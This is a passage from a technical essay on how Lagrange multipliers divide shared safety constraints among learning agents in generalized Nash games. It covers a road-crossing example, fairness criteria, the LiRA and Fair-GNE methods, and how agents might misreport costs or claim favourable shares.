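At the crossing, each extra Go earns driver 1 a reward of 1 and adds q to the risk, for which it pays λ₁q. If driver 1 sometimes goes and sometimes waits, the two must balance. The same holds for driver 2, so

1 = λ₁q and 1 = λ₂p.

Dividing one equation by the other gives λ₁/λ₂ = p/q. If the multipliers are equal, both are about 3.16, and p = q = √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The designer can instead choose another ratio r = λ₁/λ₂. With r = 4, driver 1 goes 63% of the time and driver 2 goes 16% of the time, and the multipliers are about 6.3 and 1.6.

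Driver 1 goes more often even though its penalty per unit of risk is higher. When driver 2 rarely goes, each Go by driver 1 adds little risk, so only a high penalty per unit of risk can cancel the reward.

Rosen's uniqueness theorem does not cover the crossing because the permitted set there is not convex, and equal multipliers allow three equilibria. If both multipliers are 1, one equilibrium has driver 1 always going and driver 2 going 10% of the time. Driver 2 is then indifferent between going and not going, and driver 1's penalty is only 0.1 for each Go. Reversing the roles gives another equilibrium.

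Suppose two drivers are learning, and driver 1's multiplier is always twice driver 2's as both rise from zero. Both drivers go until driver 1's multiplier passes 1. Driver 1 then waits, while driver 2 keeps going because its multiplier is only about 0.5. The multipliers settle around these values, and driver 1 goes 10% of the time. Driver 1 yields here because its multiplier is higher, but the same ratio also allows another equilibrium in which driver 1 goes twice as often as driver 2.

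### Limits on a total

Price and burden are easier to relate when the limit applies to a sum. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, discuss a game in which player 1 picks x at a cost of (x − 1)², player 2 picks y at a cost of (y − 1/2)², and x + y must not exceed 1. The players would like 1.5 in total, so they have to give up 0.5. If α is player 1's share of the two multipliers, λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), the equilibrium is

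x = 1 − α/2, y = α/2.

Player 1 therefore gives up a fraction α of the 0.5, and player 2 gives up the rest. With equal multipliers, x = 3/4 and y = 1/4.

Equal multipliers also minimise the total cost in this game. The total is 1/8, compared with 1/4 if player 1 gives up everything. (An arithmetic slip led Pustilnik and Borrelli to conclude that player 1 should give up everything.) *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) shows that equal multipliers minimise the total cost whenever the permitted set is convex and each agent's cost depends only on its own choice. This can fail without convexity, as in the crossing, where the even split has the lowest total reward of all the equilibria.

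### A blocker that moves out of the way

Equal multipliers can also select an implausible equilibrium. In Pustilnik and Borrelli's example, three cars race for one second. Car 1 has a lane to itself, while car 2 is behind car 3 in the other lane and cannot pass it. Cars 1 and 2 are each rewarded for finishing ahead of the other, and car 3 is rewarded for helping car 1. All three are penalized for effort.

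Car 2 starts at 0.5 and would reach 1.5 if the lane were clear. Car 3 starts at 0.75. The two cars are in equilibrium whenever they finish level, anywhere between 0.75 and 1.5. With equal multipliers they finish at 1.125, ahead of car 1, which reaches 1. Car 3 could have blocked the lane by staying at 0.75, but it spends effort moving forward and lets car 2 beat car 3's teammate, car 1.

Pustilnik and Borrelli compute other equilibria by scaling a common multiplier by a separate positive factor for each player, so that standard solvers still work. As car 3's factor approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches the block.

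The odd result depends on treating the constraint as shared. If car 2 moves forward, car 3 must move too, because a shared constraint makes both responsible for the gap between them. If only the car behind had to avoid a collision, car 3 would have no reason to move, and the block would be the only equilibrium.

### Is the same price fair?

Hall and colleagues argue that equal multipliers can be defended as fair only if the agents' costs are in comparable units. Engineers often make this defense because every agent then faces the same penalty per unit of the shared resource. In Hall and colleagues' example, two identical electric cars share one unit of charge and get 0.5 each. If car 1's cost function is multiplied by 3, equal multipliers give 0.659 to car 1 and 0.341 to car 2.

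Multiplying an agent's costs by 3 does not change its best responses, so the set of equilibria stays the same, with car 1 getting anything from 0.182 to 0.818. The change only triples that agent's multiplier at each equilibrium, so the agents' multipliers are equal at a different equilibrium.

At the crossing, the shift goes the other way, and the driver with more to gain goes less often. If driver 1 earns 3 for each Go instead of 1, its balance becomes 3 = λ₁q. When both drivers sometimes wait, equal multipliers then require q = 3p, so driver 1 goes 18% of the time and driver 2 goes 55%.

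Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of fairness openly and then looking for the equilibrium that scores best on it. Three common measures give different answers at the original crossing:

- Total reward is highest when one driver always goes and the other goes 10% of the time.
- The worse-off driver does best at the even split.
- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over some fallback. If the fallback is that both wait, the product is pq, which is 0.1 at every equilibrium, so this measure does not choose between them.

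The bargaining solution has the advantage that rescaling one agent's costs does not affect the choice. But someone still has to pick the fallback.

### Learning the shares during training

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, let a learning algorithm choose the division. Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier λ for the shared limit and gives each of the N agents a share ρ_i, with the shares adding up to 1. Agent i trains on

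r_i − Nλρ_i c,

where c is the shared cost. The shares set the ratios between the agents' multipliers, as in Rosen's rule, and equal shares give the usual method. The multiplier rises and falls with the total cost as before.

For games that satisfy convexity conditions like Rosen's, Cao and colleagues proved that each set of shares selects one equilibrium. Changing the shares can change the agents' total reward, but the cost stays at any limit that binds.

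Training to equilibrium for every possible set of shares would take too long, so LiRA adjusts them along the way:

1. It copies the agents in their current state several times.
2. Each copy trains for a few updates with the current shares, and the algorithm measures the total reward that results.
3. From these trials, it estimates how a small change in the shares would affect the total reward. The estimate includes an indirect effect, which is that agents with different policies also collect different data for their next update.
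4. It changes the shares in the direction that raises the total, discards the copies, and trains the real agents for a while with the new shares.

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, LiRA | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings (reward in thousands) | 3 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
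| Managing inventory (reward and cost in millions) | 400 | −596.31 | −591.36 | 21.51 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
| Harvesting a common resource | 7 | 42.73 | 50.27 | 33.24 | 36.82 | 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 64.26 | 1.017 | 0.890 | 1.00 |

LiRA had the highest average reward on every task, but the evidence is weak because each task had only three training runs (six for driving) and the results varied widely between runs. For driving, the standard deviation was about 20 for both methods, which is larger than the difference between their average rewards. On the inventory task, both methods met the second limit, but costs stayed over the first.

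In the harvest task, the cost was far below the limit. A multiplier updated in the usual way should then fall to zero, leaving no penalty to divide, so the gain probably came from early in training or from chance.

The effect of the shares is clearest in the buildings. In one matched pair of runs, two of the three buildings were too cold with equal shares. LiRA gave those two shares of 0.395 and 0.387 and the third 0.218. The two cold buildings then cooled less, which made them more comfortable and saved electricity. But either could already have improved its comfort with equal shares by cooling less, without adding to the load on the grid. So the agents with equal shares were probably not at an equilibrium, and LiRA may have corrected poor training rather than chosen a better equilibrium.

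The result is also sensitive to settings. Cao and colleagues tried six small variations on the building task, and three did worse than equal shares. They used the same three training seeds for this search as for the main result, which could make the chosen setting look better than it is.

In the building task, giving each agent its own multiplier produced exactly the same results as equal shares, because all the multipliers started at the same value and responded to the same total cost. Using separate multipliers is therefore not enough to determine which agents should use less of the shared limit.

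### Fairness as a limit

Another approach is to put fairness into the limit itself. Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation*, simulate three healthcare workers who resuscitate a patient. Their method, Fair-GNE, measures how evenly they divide the work with Jain's index,

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)² / (3(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)),

where w_i is the number of tasks that worker i completes. The index is 1 if all do the same amount and 1/3 if one worker does everything. The shared limit requires the index to be at least some threshold on average, and a single multiplier enforces it.

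With a threshold of 0.85, the index averaged 0.89 over three training runs, and the team completed 86% of its resuscitations. The methods with a fixed penalty for uneven work, or no penalty, all had an index of 0.33, which means one worker did everything. But the fixed-penalty methods had higher success rates, 95% and 96%.

The results for lower thresholds are hard to interpret. With a threshold of 0.75, the index averaged 0.44, yet Ekpo and colleagues report that 95% of episodes met the threshold. The figures cannot describe the same episodes, because if 95% of them had met the threshold, the average would be above 0.7. Ekpo and colleagues' argument that the method converges is also too general, since it would apply to the two-by-two game, where the agents alternate forever without converging.

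All three workers receive the same reward, so none has a reason to resist doing more work. Fair-GNE shows that a multiplier can enforce an even workload in a team, but it does not test whether agents with competing interests would accept one.

### When each agent has its own constraint

Rosen's rule uses a common multiplier, so it applies only when the agents share a limit. Tatarenko and Hacker (2025), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs*, study games in which each agent has its own constraints. They assume that costs are quadratic, each agent's cost is convex in that agent's own choice, the constraints are linear equations, and an equilibrium exists. They do not need the usual monotonicity condition, which limits how strongly the agents' incentives can conflict.

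The method turns the conditions for equilibrium into a single sum of squares that is zero exactly at an equilibrium. For each agent, one term measures how far its priced cost is from being at a minimum, and another measures how far the agent is from meeting its constraints.

The two robots that cycled forever under best-response dynamics show how this helps. Suppose robot 1 must now work exactly 0.1 less than robot 2, and together they must work exactly 0.9. Taking turns still cycles. The sum of squares is

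(1 − λ₁)² + (1 + λ₂)² + (q − p − 0.1)² + (p + q − 0.9)²,

which is zero at p = 0.4, q = 0.5. (With equations, multipliers may be negative.) Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 brings p and q 40% closer to these values at every step.

In general, if the agents can compute gradients and communicate, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If they observe only their own costs and constraint violations, the expected error after t steps is on the order of 1/t. In that case, they must try four joint actions per step, and a central aggregator must add up their measurements.

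The method does not extend directly to "at most" limits, which include nearly all the safety limits in earlier sections. Such a limit adds the condition that an agent's Lagrange multiplier can be positive only if its limit binds. The problem is then no longer convex, so a search may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

### Who sets the shares?

LiRA needs a central trainer that can see every agent's reward and can copy and restart every agent. A company that trains its own fleet could run such a trainer, but competing manufacturers probably would not allow one. The penalty also exists only during training, so a self-interested agent could ignore it and train on its real reward.

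An operator could charge the price in real money instead. At the even split of the crossing, each driver would pay 3.16 × 0.1 = 0.316, which is all it earns by going. The drivers would have little reason to accept this unless the operator returned the money in a way that did not depend on how often each went.

The agents have a reason to lie if the operator relies on their reports. Either of the electric cars gets more charge by exaggerating its costs. If both exaggerate by the same factor, each gets 0.5 again, and the operator can no longer learn from the reports which car needs the charge more.

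Agents could also try to claim a favourable share. Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing*, computed equilibria for two identical racing cars and found that a car can lower its cost by taking a smaller multiplier, which they interpret as driving more aggressively. They then simulated races in which one car's multiplier was 5% of its rival's, while the rival assumed the multipliers were equal.

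In such a race only one car is aggressive. If both players in the game with x + y ≤ 1 assume that the other will give way, they choose x = 1 and y = 1/2, and the total of 1.5 breaks the limit. The two choices come from different equilibria. Self-interested agents therefore have to agree on the shares before they act, or accept someone else's decision. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, note that even their fairly decentralised algorithms need repeated coordination to enforce a shared limit.
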